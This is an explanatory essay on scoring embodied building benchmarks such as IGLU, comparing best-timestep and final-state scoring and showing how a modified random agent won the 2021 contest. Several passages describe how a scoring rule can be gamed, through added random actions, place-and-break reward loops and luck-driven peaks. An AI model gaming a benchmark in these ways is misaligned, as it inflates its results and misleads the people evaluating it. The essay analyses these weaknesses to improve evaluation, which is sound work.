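# Scoring embodied building benchmarks: the best timestep or the final state

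## How a building task is run and scored

An embodied building benchmark tests whether an artificial agent can follow instructions to build something in a simulated world. The agent is embodied in that it has a position in that world, sees what is in front of it, and has to walk to a spot before it can place a block there. A program scores how closely the blocks in the world match the target structure, which is the arrangement of coloured blocks the agent had to build.

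IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) is a benchmark of this kind. Researchers from Microsoft Research and several other institutions ran it as a contest at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. Between the two contests, they changed how they score an episode. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting world until the agent stops, the task is complete or time runs out. Each timestep in an episode consists of one action by the agent and the resulting state of the world.

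### The Architect, the Builder and the building zone

In an IGLU task, the Architect sees the target structure and describes in words how to build it, and the Builder works from that description without seeing the target. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021) took both names from an earlier collection of 509 dialogues in which two people typed to each other while one of them built in Minecraft. In the contest's building task, a trained agent takes the Builder's place. It receives the transcript of a past conversation instead of working with a live Architect, so it cannot ask questions.

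AIcrowd hosted the second contest, and its contest page, *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge*, divides this text into two parts. The earlier utterances describe blocks that are already in place when the episode begins, and the later ones describe what the agent still has to do. One instruction asks for a stack of four yellow blocks. Others also involve removing blocks, such as taking away two purple blocks before placing three green ones diagonally.

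The building zone is 11 cells wide, 11 cells deep and 9 cells high, or 1,089 cells in total. Each cell holds either air or a block in one of six colours (blue, yellow, green, orange, purple or red), and in 2021 the Builder carried 20 blocks of each colour. According to IGLU's documentation for the 2021 environment, an agent under evaluation received a small picture from its own point of view, a count of its remaining blocks, a compass reading and the conversation, but no map of the zone.

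*IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) lists fourteen basic actions: do nothing, step in one of four directions, jump, break a block, place a block, or select one of six colours. The agent can also turn its camera. Each action adds or removes at most one block, so even the column of four yellow blocks takes many more than four timesteps, most of which change nothing in the zone.

### From blocks to an F1 score

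The F1 score counts blocks and leaves out empty cells. Scoring the share of all cells that are correct would give an empty zone a high score, because the target is nearly all air. If the target is the yellow column, an empty zone is correct in 1,085 of 1,089 cells and would score 0.996.

Let *b* be the number of blocks built, *t* the number of blocks in the target, and *m* the number of matching blocks, those with the right colour in the right place. Precision is the share of built blocks that are right, *m/b*. Recall is the share of target blocks that the agent has placed, *m/t*. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one:

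F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the fractions put in, the numerator becomes 2*m*²/(*bt*) and the denominator becomes *m*/*b* + *m*/*t* = *m*(*b* + *t*)/(*bt*). The common factor *m*/(*bt*) cancels and leaves

F1 = 2*m* / (*b* + *t*)

The short form makes it easier to see that a surplus block lowers F1 by raising *b*, and a missing block lowers it by keeping *m* down. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' latest account of the contests, swaps the names "precision" and "recall" in its published algorithm, but F1 is unchanged because both enter the formula in the same way.

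Suppose the target is the column of four yellow blocks, the zone is empty at the start, and the Builder leaves a stack of two yellow blocks with a blue block beside it. Then *m* = 2, *b* = 3 and *t* = 4. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

The 2021 environment decided which blocks were in the right place by sliding the built structure across the horizontal plane, turning it by quarter turns, and keeping the position that gave the most matches. A column therefore counts wherever it stands. IGLU illustrates the rule with an L-shaped target and two blocks that touch only at a corner. Both blocks count because the L can be positioned to cover them, and the agent has to finish the L around them.

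It is less clear how far this tolerance carried over into the later F1 score. Mohanty and colleagues print an algorithm that looks for the best alignment before counting matches, but they write in their discussion that the automatic metrics ignore shifts. Where the tolerance applies, one yellow block dropped anywhere on the ground matches the foot of the column and already gives an F1 of 2/5, or 0.4.

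### One episode, many scores

F1 can be calculated after any timestep, so an episode produces a series of F1 scores. The table shows one possible way to reach the example structure, omitting timesteps in which the Builder only moves or looks around. The last column shows the reward the 2021 environment would have given.

| Builder's action | *m* | *b* | F1 | Reward (2021 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
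| Places a yellow block | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | +2 |
| Places a second yellow block on top | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | +2 |
| Places a third yellow block on top | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | +2 |
| Places a red block on top | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Breaks the red block | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | +1 |
| Breaks the top yellow block | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | −2 |
| Places a blue block on the ground | 2 | 3 | 0.57 | −1 |

To rank agents over many tasks, a benchmark needs one number per episode. Best-timestep scoring takes the highest score in the series, here 0.86, for a structure that the Builder later took apart. Final-state scoring takes the score at the end of the episode, here 0.57.

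The remaining option is to add up the rewards, the numbers that an environment returns after each timestep to signal progress to a learning agent. In the 2021 contest, the reward was +2 when the best match grew and −2 when it shrank, according to Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) in their report, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. If the match was unchanged, the reward was −1 for placing a block and +1 for removing one. The contest used the average of these sums over all episodes as one of its three scores.

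This total depends only on the final structure, however the Builder reached it, even though it sums the rewards from every step. Placing a matching block raises both *m* and *b* by one and adds 2 to the total. Placing a useless block raises only *b* and subtracts 1. Removing either kind reverses its effect. If the zone starts empty, the total is therefore always 3*m* − *b* at the last timestep. Here that is 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, which matches the sum of the column of rewards.

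The 2022 environment used a simpler reward, the change in *m* since the previous timestep. These rewards add up to the final *m* minus the starting *m*, or 2 in the example. That total also depends only on the final state, but it doesn't penalize surplus blocks, so the Builder could leave many wrong ones around the column without losing reward. The sum of rewards in IGLU is therefore closer to final-state scoring than to best-timestep scoring. This is true only because negative rewards cancel earlier gains when progress is undone. If the environment gave +2 for progress and no penalty for undoing it, an agent could repeatedly place and break the same yellow block and collect the reward each time.

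### How an episode ends

Final-state scoring makes a good deal depend on when the last timestep comes. In the 2022 contest an episode could end because the structure was complete, because time ran out, or because the agent chose to stop. (The 2021 environment also broke off at once if the agent left the building zone.)

With automatic completion, the program compares the world with the target and ends the episode as soon as they match, even if the agent hasn't noticed that it has finished. The last timestep is then also the best one. This amounts to oracle stopping, which means using knowledge of the answer that the agent lacks to end an episode at its best moment, but it happens only at a perfect match. If the agent gets only three of four blocks right, the episode continues and the agent may make the structure worse. Best-timestep and final-state scoring can therefore disagree only about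 episodes in which the agent never completed the structure.

The time limit can cut an agent off partway through a sensible sequence of steps. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022), which describes the baseline agent for the 2022 contest, gives the limit as 500 timesteps. According to the paper, when a block has to hang in the air, the agent builds a full tower up to it, builds a second tower to stand on, removes the supports, and finally removes the second tower.

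If the target is one green block with two empty cells beneath it, then *m* = 1 and *b* = 3 once the first tower is up, so F1 is 0.5. Adding two more blocks for the second tower lowers F1 to 0.33, even though the agent is doing everything right. F1 reaches 1 only when all the scaffolding is gone. If the 500 timesteps run out while both towers stand, final-state scoring gives the agent 0.33.

An agent uses the stop action to declare that it has finished. Kiseleva and colleagues added the action in 2022, explaining that an agent has no control over when the time limit falls. The action is useful under final-state scoring because an agent that recognises a good structure can end the episode before damaging it. Final-state scoring therefore also tests whether an agent can recognise when its work is done. Under best-timestep scoring the action is no use, because continuing until time runs out can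 raise an agent's maximum score but never lower it.

### The random agent and the idle agent

One can test the metric by scoring two agents that ignore the instructions. A random agent picks each action by chance. An idle agent does nothing, so the starting world stays unchanged. Neither has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a good score for either is a sign that the metric rewards degenerate behaviour, which earns a good score without that ability.

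If the random agent draws evenly from the fourteen actions of 2022 and uses all 500 timesteps, it will try to place a block about 36 times and try to break one about as often. Many of those attempts will fail because no surface is within reach or there is no block to break. The rest will produce a series of small, unplanned structures in the zone. The score the random agent earns along the way is the baseline for judging every trained agent's result.

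Scoring can also give an idle agent credit for blocks that were already there. Suppose the target has ten blocks and six of them are in place at the start, with no others in the zone. If the program compares the whole zone with the whole target, then *m* = 6, *b* = 6 and *t* = 10, and doing nothing scores 12/16, or 0.75. If it compares only changes, the agent has made none of the four required and scores 0. The organisers' plan for 2022 seems to describe the first method, comparing the snapshot of the zone with the target structure. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on that contest, describes the second, which compares the difference between the starting world and the final snapshot with the blocks that the agent had to add or remove.

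Trained agents can behave much like these two. After the 2022 contest, the organisers let people play the Architect live with three of the agents. Mohanty and colleagues record that one participant said the winning agent placed blocks but "would always also instantly delete them", and that another found the same agent largely unresponsive. In 2021, a modified random agent had won the building task, and the organisers changed the metric the following year.

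Should a building benchmark score an episode by its best structure at any timestep or by its final structure? Which agents would score higher under each rule without being better builders?

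## Why the best timestep favours erratic agents

Best-timestep scoring favours agents whose scores fluctuate a lot during an episode, because it counts only the highest score reached. The size of the advantage depends mainly on how long the episode lasts and how much the score fluctuates.

### The best score and the last score

Suppose an episode lasts *T* timesteps, and let *s*(*i*) be the score of the world after timestep *i*. Best-timestep scoring gives the episode the largest of the numbers *s*(1), *s*(2), …, *s*(*T*). Final-state scoring gives it *s*(*T*). Since *s*(*T*) is itself on the list, the largest number can't be smaller:

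max{*s*(1), …, *s*(*T*)} ≥ *s*(*T*)

The gap is the left side minus the right side. It is zero if the episode ends at its highest score, and positive if the agent has fallen back from an earlier peak. An extra timestep adds a number to the list, so it can raise the best score but never lower it, while the last score can go either way. (The same inequality applies to other maximums, such as IGLU's search for the best alignment, or the practice in some robotics papers of picking the best saved version of an agent from its training.)

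The F1 score is 2*m*/(*b* + *t*). Placing a matching block adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which always raises F1 because it moves the fraction towards 2 and F1 never exceeds 1. Removing a block that doesn't match reduces the denominator, which also raises F1 if at least one block matches. An agent that makes only these two kinds of change never lowers its score, so there is no gap between its best and final scores.

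An agent lowers its F1 when it breaks a matching block, or when it places a useless block once something matches. Either action leaves the final score below the best score unless the agent makes up the loss before the end. A builder that puts up scaffolding and then removes all of it has no such gap, even though its score drops while the scaffolding is up.

For a yes-or-no goal, each *s*(*i*) is 0 or 1, and best-timestep scoring becomes any-step success. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), a paper on training robots to reach goals, calls this rule "latched". Once the goal condition has held, the episode counts as a success even if the condition later stops holding. The average gap over many episodes is then the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but no longer met it at the end.

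### Many small chances

The simplest model of an erratic agent gives it a fresh chance at every timestep. Suppose the world has probability *p* of being correct after each timestep, whatever it looked like before. The last timestep is then correct with probability *p*. Any-step success fails only if all *T* timesteps miss, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, so

chance of any-step success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

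For *p* = 0.01 the two rules give these results:

| Timesteps *T* | Any-step success | End success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 69 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.010 |

At 500 timesteps, the limit in the 2022 IGLU contest, this agent almost always succeeds if any timestep counts and almost never if only the final state counts. An agent that reaches the goal in 60% of episodes and stays there scores 0.60 either way. On any-step success, the agent that relies on chance scores 39 percentage points higher than the one that stays at the goal, and on end success it scores 59 points lower.

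The model overestimates this effect because a building world doesn't change completely at every timestep. After a wrong structure, the next one is usually the same or nearly the same, so the agent has fewer independent chances than timesteps.

Suppose the world changes only once every 50 timesteps, and each new world again has a 1% chance of being correct. The agent then has 10 chances in 500 timesteps instead of 500, and any-step success falls from 0.993 to 0.096. If the world never changes, any-step success falls to 0.01, the same as end success.

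In all these cases, an episode has 5 correct timesteps on average, because each of its 500 timesteps has a 1% chance of being correct. Correlation changes how the correct timesteps are distributed across episodes. With independent timesteps, nearly every episode has a few. With a change every 50 timesteps, about nine in ten episodes have none, and the rest have 50 or more.

An agent can also do better than independent random guessing. Suppose the target is one of 100 possible structures, and the agent can show a different one at each timestep. Without understanding the instruction, it can go through them in order and be certain to hit the target within 100 timesteps, compared with a 63% chance if it picks at random each time.

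How much of this applies to building depends on *p*, and 0.01 is high for an exact match. IGLU's zone has 1,089 cells and blocks come in six colours, so there are 6,534 ways to place one block, and only one of them exactly matches a single-block target. If position doesn't matter, as under IGLU's 2021 matching rule, only the colour has to be right and one placement in six succeeds. With larger targets, a random agent rarely builds the whole structure, and its gain comes from partial matches.

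### A score that wanders

Partial matches make the score move up and down in small steps. The standard model for this is a fair random walk, which starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each timestep. Its average final position is therefore 0.

Its best position doesn't average out in the same way. With two timesteps, there are four equally likely paths:

| Path | Final position | Best position |
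|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 2 | 2 |
| Up, down | 0 | 1 |
| Down, up | 0 | 0 |
| Down, down | −2 | 0 |

The final positions average 0 and the best positions average 3/4. (The start counts as a position, so the best is never negative.)

For longer walks, *How Far Might We Walk at Random?* (Finch, 2018) gives the expected best position as approximately √(2*T*/π) − 1/2. With *T* = 500, this is about 17. Since the average final position is still 0, the average gap is also about 17. The gap grows with the square root of the episode's length, so it roughly doubles when the episode is four times as long.

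The reason is a symmetry. Take all the paths that have touched some height *k*. From that moment on, each path is as likely to go up as down, so for every path that ends below *k* there is a mirror-image path that ends equally far above it. This gives

P(best ≥ *k*) = 2 × P(last > *k*) + P(last = *k*)

In other words, a walk is about twice as likely to have touched a good height as to finish above it.

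The gap also grows with the size of the steps. Comtet and Majumdar prove this in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum* for steps of varying size, as long as ups and downs are equally likely and the sizes have a finite variance. The expected best position is σ√(2*T*/π) plus a constant that doesn't depend on *T*, where σ is the standard deviation of one step. An agent whose score moves twice as far at each timestep therefore has about twice the gap. If only one timestep in ten moves the score by 1, σ falls to about 0.32 and the expected best after 500 timesteps falls from 17 to about 5.

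Unlike a fair walk, a random builder's score tends to drift downwards once it has some matches to lose, because the builder is more likely to place a useless block than a matching one. Finch shows that the best position of a downward walk stops growing. If the walk goes up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, its expected best position levels off at 2, while its average position after 500 timesteps is −100, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from the fall.

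The F1 score also can't go below 0. For a fair walk with such a floor, Finch gives an expected best position of about √(π*T*/2) after *T* timesteps, or 28 after 500. The average final position is about 18, so the gap shrinks to about 10. When a walk has both a floor and a downward drift, its expected best grows at most with the logarithm of the episode's length, because it can start climbing again each time it returns to the floor.

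The two models therefore predict a bias in the same direction but of very different sizes. Finding the size for a given benchmark requires running a random agent on it and calculating both scores.

### A reversed ranking

An invented example shows how the gap can change which agent wins. The target has ten blocks and the zone starts empty. One agent is erratic but gets lucky early, and three of its first five blocks match the target. It keeps building until time runs out, when the zone holds 60 blocks, six of which match. The other agent is careful. It places three blocks, two of which match, and then uses the stop action.

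| Structure | *m* | *b* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent at its best timestep | 3 | 5 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Erratic agent at the end | 6 | 60 | 12/70 = 0.17 |
| Careful agent, at its best and at the end | 2 | 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

Best-timestep scoring puts the erratic agent first, by 0.40 to 0.31. Final-state scoring puts the careful agent first, by 0.31 to 0.17.

The careful agent isn't a good builder either, as it leaves most of the structure unbuilt. But to finish its structure, someone would have to remove one block and add eight, which is nine changes. To finish the erratic agent's structure, they would have to remove 54 and add four, which is 58.

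After its peak, the erratic agent doubled its matches but lost more than half of its F1 score. A new block raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, the chance must be above 0.20, but only three of the agent's last 55 blocks added a match, a rate of about 0.05. The required chance rises with the score, so a high score reached by luck is hard to maintain.

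The example also depends on F1 penalising surplus blocks. If the benchmark counted only matches in the final state, the erratic agent would still rank first, by six matches to two.

### Oracle stopping

Automatic completion is equivalent to oracle stopping only when the structure is perfect. Best-timestep scoring is equivalent to it in every episode, because it gives the score the final state would have received if the episode had ended at its peak. The agent doesn't have to recognise a good structure, because the scoring selects the best one.

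In robot navigation, an episode normally ends when the agent stops or runs out of timesteps, and success depends on where the agent is at that moment, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Success at any timestep has a separate name, the oracle success rate.

Oracle stopping supplies two things an agent may not know: how good the world is now and whether it will get better. The two probability models distinguish the effects of these. In the model with independent chances, being able to recognise a correct world is enough to match oracle stopping, because the agent could stop at the first correct world and succeed in 99.3% of episodes.

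In the fair random walk, an agent gains nothing on average from recognising a good position. Even if it knows its exact position at every timestep, it can't know whether the next steps will go up or down. By the optional stopping theorem, every stopping rule that uses only the past leaves the average final position at 0 when the time limit is fixed. The whole advantage of 17 therefore comes from knowing the future. Unlike the agents in either model, a real builder that remembers a better structure can go back and rebuild it.

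In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how well current agents recognise that they have finished. They gave 20 AI models 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object or opening a fridge. Each model saw only the view in front of it and had to end the episode with a report on the outcome. One score is the share of episodes in which the goal condition held at the end, and the other counts only those in which the report was also correct.

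| Model | Goal held at the end | Goal held and correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% | 26.4% |

Doubao and InternVL are almost equal on the first score but 19.7 points apart on the second, and the two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B rank in opposite orders on the two. An evaluation that does the recognising for the agent therefore raises some models' scores far more than others', from 1.3 points for Gemini to 22.5 for InternVL.

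InternVL mostly struggled because it kept acting after reaching the goal. The goal condition held at the end of 399 of its episodes, and in 201 of these it never sent a report. Chen and colleagues call this "post-attainment drift". Models that reported correctly did so, on average, no more than two timesteps after first reaching the goal, so a model usually reported quickly or not at all.

Better control of the body didn't fix the problem. When Chen and colleagues told the models whenever something blocked their path or was out of reach, Gemini gained 13.0 points on the stricter score. InternVL bumped into things much less often but gained only 1.5 points.

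These results are about recognition. They don't cover the other half of the bias, which is the credit any-step success gives to an agent that reaches the goal and then undoes it. Both scores are based on the state of the world when the episode ends, so such an agent gets no credit under either.

Several recent robotics papers count an attempt as successful if it meets the goal at any step. In *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate robots, a program checks the goal condition at every simulation step and records a success even if the final state no longer meets it. The agent's statement that it has finished doesn't affect the result. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using a model's judgement of video, also counts brief successes, such as lifting an object for a moment, and justifies this by earlier practice in the field.

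### When the maximum is a fair measure

The best argument for using the maximum score is that building and stopping are different skills. If an agent places nine of ten blocks correctly and then knocks some down, the maximum still shows how much it built, which a low final score would hide. This helps a researcher who wants to know what to fix. The difference between the two scores is the most that better stopping could have added to that run's score.

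Scoring the best timestep also helps an agent that has no way to stop. If only the final state counted, an agent that alternates between a good structure and a slightly worse one would get a score that depends on where in the cycle it reaches the limit.

This argument works only if the agent's skill produced the peak. In the model with independent chances, a correct world was "within reach" in 99.3% of episodes, but that shows only that the agent kept moving. Scoring a random agent under the same rule would test for this. If it scores close to zero, luck can't explain a high maximum, which is then good evidence of ability.

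It also matters who will decide when to stop once the agent is in use. In a live IGLU game, the Architect can see the target and could tell the Builder to stop, so the maximum score might be a reasonable, if optimistic, estimate of what the pair would achieve. If the Builder works alone, nobody can stop it at the best timestep, and the person who gave the instruction gets whatever is standing at the end. Some tasks only need to succeed once, such as a robot ringing a bell, and what the agent does afterwards doesn't matter.

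When agents can't stop, the evaluator can avoid most of the bias without oracle stopping by scoring every structure at the same timestep. The evaluator chooses this cut-off, for example timestep 200, using practice tasks. An agent that improves and later deteriorates can then get credit for its good phase. Luck doesn't raise the average score, because at any fixed timestep the agent with independent chances still succeeds 1% of the time and the fair walk still averages 0. However, a cut-off that suits short tasks may interrupt long ones.

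### Inflation, reversal and the incentive to add randomness

Scoring the best timestep can raise scores without changing any ranking. If every agent's best score were 0.10 above its final score, the order would stay the same, but anyone who read the scores as a measure of what the agents leave standing would overestimate it. Publishing the random agent's score under the same rule would help these readers see how much of a score chance can produce.

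Two agents change order only if their gaps differ by more than their final scores do. In the example with ten target blocks, the careful agent leads by 0.14 at the end, but the erratic agent's gap is 0.23 and the careful agent's is zero, so the order reverses. Reversals are therefore most likely between agents with similar final scores and different styles, and least likely between two versions of the same steady agent.

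Any-step success can also encourage designers to add random actions, even before it has changed any ranking. Suppose an agent reaches a yes-or-no goal in 30% of episodes and then stands still. Its designer adds one line of code that makes it act at random for the rest of the time, and it now reaches the goal in a tenth of the episodes it would otherwise fail. Any-step success rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The random actions can't lower this score, because a success still counts if later actions undo it. Under end success, the same line of code could ruin many of the original 30%.

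A designer who tries several amounts of randomness and keeps whichever scores highest will tend to end up with too much, even without intending to. A modified random agent won IGLU's first contest, and Kiseleva and colleagues gave uniformly random actions as their example of the behaviour that scoring by the maximum had favoured there.

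## IGLU 2021: a building contest won by a modified random agent

The 2021 contest had one track for Architects and one for Builders. In the Architect track, entrants wrote programs that generate building instructions, and no team beat the organisers' baseline. IGLU's call for participation offered $5,000 for first place in the Builder track. A team named Hybrid Intelligence won that track with an agent that acted at random except when choosing colours.

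### The task and the baselines

In their report on the contest, Kiseleva and colleagues called the task "silent Builder" because the agent couldn't ask about unclear instructions. Entrants uploaded their agents' code to the contest platform CodaLab, which ran and scored the agents. The organisers had split the past conversations into subtasks, such as building a column five blocks tall, each with its own starting world and target.

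The conversations covered very different structures. IGLU's documentation page *Tasking the environment* lists 157 targets, with names like "umbrella" and "suspension_bridge", and gives block counts for 156 of them. The smallest have 3 blocks, the largest has 68, and the average is 23. An agent that had learned to build one of these would still be unable to build most of the others.

The organisers' baselines had this limitation, since Kiseleva and colleagues trained each of them on a single target. The agents that received the zone as a grid of blocks solved only the simplest targets, such as an L of five blocks. An agent that learned from images with the IMPALA algorithm placed 12 blocks correctly in an 18-block task after 20 million timesteps. Another, Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and practises inside it, did about as well after 2 million.

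Training in the 2021 environment was slow. In their plan for 2022, Kiseleva and colleagues said the Minecraft software behind it restricted experiments. They reported that its replacement ran at 4,000 timesteps per second with images, 20 times the old speed, which implies about 200 for the 2021 environment. At that speed, a single copy would need 28 hours to run 20 million timesteps, and 58 days to run the billion that the organisers later used to train a general-purpose baseline. A team that wanted to train a general builder in 2021 was therefore at a serious disadvantage to a team that trained only a colour detector.

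### Three published scores

The contest defined three scores, each an average over *N* evaluation episodes:

reward score = (1/*N*) × Σ *g*(*i*)

success score = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*i*)

completion rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *ρ*(*i*))

Here *g*(*i*) is the sum of the rewards in episode *i*, and *c*(*i*) is 1 if the agent completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't. *ρ*(*i*) is the normalised Hamming distance between the built structure and the target, meaning the number of cells in which they differ divided by some total, which may be fixed or vary.

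These scores can rank erratic agents differently. An episode that starts with an empty zone earns a total reward of 3*m* − *b*, where *m* is the number of matching blocks and *b* is the number of standing blocks. An idle agent earns 0, so it beats a random builder on reward whenever fewer than a third of the builder's standing blocks end up matching. The completion rate may rank the same two agents the other way round, depending on how the program normalises the distance.

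Kiseleva and colleagues gave the same formulas in their proposal before the contest, but neither the proposal nor the report defines the divisor, which greatly affects the score. In the earlier example, the target is a column of four yellow blocks, and the Builder leaves two yellow blocks and a blue one. With the best alignment, two yellow blocks are missing and the blue one is extra, so the structures differ in three cells.

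| Divisor | Idle agent | Two yellow blocks and a blue one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,089 cells of the zone | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Blocks in the target | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cells that hold a block in either structure | 0 | 0.40 |

The contest can't have divided by all 1,089 cells, which would give an idle agent nearly full marks. With that divisor, the winning completion rate of 0.365 would require about 690 wrong cells in a typical episode. The Builder carried only 120 blocks and the largest listed target has 68, so from an empty zone it could get at most 188 cells wrong, for a score of 0.83. Blocks already there at the start would lower that minimum score a little, but nowhere near 0.365. The program must have used a smaller divisor or a formula other than the printed one.

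If the divisor was the number of blocks in the target, the score has no lower limit. Sixty useless blocks around an unbuilt yellow column give 64 wrong cells and a score of −15. A random agent could hardly have won on final states then, but it could have won on best timesteps, because surplus blocks placed after the best timestep wouldn't have counted. If the divisor was instead the number of cells that hold a block in either structure, the score stays between 0 and 1, and surplus blocks lower it less.

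### The two leading entries

The track had 37 registered participants and 96 submissions. Hybrid Intelligence came first with a completion rate of 0.365, and NeuroAI came second with 0.34. Kiseleva and colleagues give no reward score or success score for either team, so it isn't known how often either agent finished a structure.

They don't give the number of evaluation episodes either, and it takes many episodes to distinguish a lead of 0.025 from noise. If each agent's single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure) and the two agents' scores are independent, the lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,150 episodes per agent. Running both agents on the same tasks would reduce this number, but with a few dozen episodes the order of the top two could easily be luck.

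The winning team began with the random agent. Anyone who had installed the environment already had one, because the sample code in IGLU's documentation chooses each action at random. According to IGLU, the 2021 controls included separate switches for placing and breaking a block, and an agent set every control at each timestep. A random agent therefore tried to place a block in half of all timesteps. Its 2022 counterpart picks one of fourteen actions at a time, so it tries to place a block in one timestep in fourteen. The 2021 agent also picked a colour in six timesteps out of seven, because its colour control had one setting for each of six colours and one that kept the current block.

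Hybrid Intelligence changed only how the random agent chose colours. The team trained a classifier to detect which colours the conversation called for. The agent then drew each colour from the detected set with probability 1 − *ε*. With a small probability *ε*, it could pick a colour outside that set, which gave it a chance to recover when the classifier missed one. If the classifier detects yellow and blue and *ε* is 0.1 (the report doesn't give the team's value), the agent picks each of these about 45% of the time, and the other four colours share at most 10%. The unmodified random agent picks each of the six colours about 17% of the time.

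The list of targets gives an idea of how much this helps. The 156 targets with known counts use 3.4 colours on average; 88 use three or fewer, and only 18 use all six. When an agent puts a block in a cell that the target fills, a colour drawn at random from all six is right with probability 1/6, or 0.17. Drawing only from the target's own colours raises that probability to an average of 0.36 over the list. The gain could be larger or smaller on a single subtask, since one step may need only one colour while the conversation mentions several.

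The winning agent made no other use of the instructions. It could not distinguish "a column five tall" from "a row of five", or tell whether it had already built either.

NeuroAI's agent at least attempted the whole task, in three stages:

- A text model predicted the target structure from the conversation, as a three-dimensional grid of blocks. The team kept a small existing language model, DistilRoBERTa, unchanged and trained an additional part on top of it.
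- An image network compressed the agent's view into a short list of numbers. The team had trained this network on episodes of random behaviour.
- A control network combined the predicted grid with the compressed view and chose the next action. The team trained it by trial and error with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on an enlarged set of tasks in a planned order.

Errors accumulate in a design like this. If the text model predicts a row where the instruction describes a column, the control network will try to build the row, and even a perfect prediction helps little if the agent can't get the blocks into place. The winning agent didn't predict the structure, so it couldn't make prediction errors. A partly trained system can therefore lose to one that only gets the colours right, though this doesn't make the winner a better builder.

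### Why colour mattered more than position

Random placement would have been hopeless if the blocks had to be in particular cells, but the search for the best alignment mostly removed that requirement.

The algorithm, which Kiseleva and colleagues give in their plan for 2022, tries shifts of up to 11 cells in either direction along both horizontal axes, in each of the four orientations. That would be 4 × 23 × 23 = 2,116 alignments, but the organisers skipped shifts that would cut off part of the target.

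The search never moves anything up or down or swaps colours. A misplaced block on the ground can therefore still match after a horizontal shift, but a block whose colour isn't in the target can't match under any alignment.

Consider a flat L of three orange blocks. An agent drops three blocks on random cells of the ground, which has 121 cells. There are 287,980 ways to choose three cells, and only one of them is the target's own position. But an L fits on the ground in 400 ways, with 100 positions for each of four orientations, and under the alignment search they all count. The agent's chance of completing the L with these three blocks is:

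| | Colours drawn from all six | Only orange |
|---|---|---|
| L in one fixed position | 1 in 62 million | 1 in 287,980 |
| L anywhere, in any orientation | 1 in 155,500 | 1 in 720 |

Knowing the colour makes success 216 times as likely in both rows, but only with the alignment search does the random agent have a realistic chance of occasional success.

Partial matches show the effect of colour more clearly. Any two orange blocks that touch at a side or a corner match two blocks of the L in some alignment. If the agent scatters ten blocks over the ground, an average of 2.6 pairs touch. All of these pairs count if every block is orange. If the agent picks each block's colour at random from the six available, only one pair in 36 is all orange, so the average number of all-orange pairs falls to 0.07. An agent that places only orange blocks will therefore usually get two of the three blocks right,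 compared with one for an agent that picks colours at random.

The other eight orange blocks are surplus and lower any score that penalises extra blocks. A maximum over timesteps also removes this penalty, because it takes the score from the moment the second orange block landed next to the first. With both maximums, the agent doesn't need to choose where a block should go or when to stop. It still needs to choose the right colour, which is the only thing the winning team had taught its agent.

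### What the records say about the timestep rule

The evidence that the 2021 contest used a maximum over timesteps comes from the organisers' plan for the following year, in which Kiseleva and colleagues write that they had made "an additional maximization over timesteps of the metric". This was presumably additional to the maximum over alignments, which was already part of the reward.

The plan gives uniformly random actions as an example of what taking the maximum over timesteps favoured, but it doesn't name Hybrid Intelligence. The organisers' report on the 2021 contest describes the team's method in detail but doesn't mention a maximum over timesteps, even in its three formulas. It recommends only that future work invest more in the automatic evaluation of Builders. The link between the rule and the winner is therefore an inference from two documents.

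The inference is plausible because largely the same people wrote both documents, the plan looks back on a single contest, and a random agent with one modification won that contest. But the organisers may instead have noticed the problem when they ran a random agent of their own. Their example is an agent that is uniformly random over actions, which the winner was not.

The plan also doesn't specify which of the three scores "the metric" was. It was most likely the completion rate, since that decided the ranking and is the only score that taking the maximum would clearly change. The reward score already adds up the rewards from a whole episode, and taking the maximum wouldn't change the success score if an episode ends as soon as the structure is complete.

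Even if the rule helped the winner, it may not have decided the contest. Hybrid Intelligence led NeuroAI by 0.025 on the published completion rates. Assuming these were best-timestep scores, NeuroAI would have come first on final states only if Hybrid Intelligence's score dropped over 0.025 more than NeuroAI's between the best timestep and the final state. An agent that keeps placing and breaking blocks at random until the end could easily have such a drop. But NeuroAI's agent may also have been erratic, and neither agent's drop is known.

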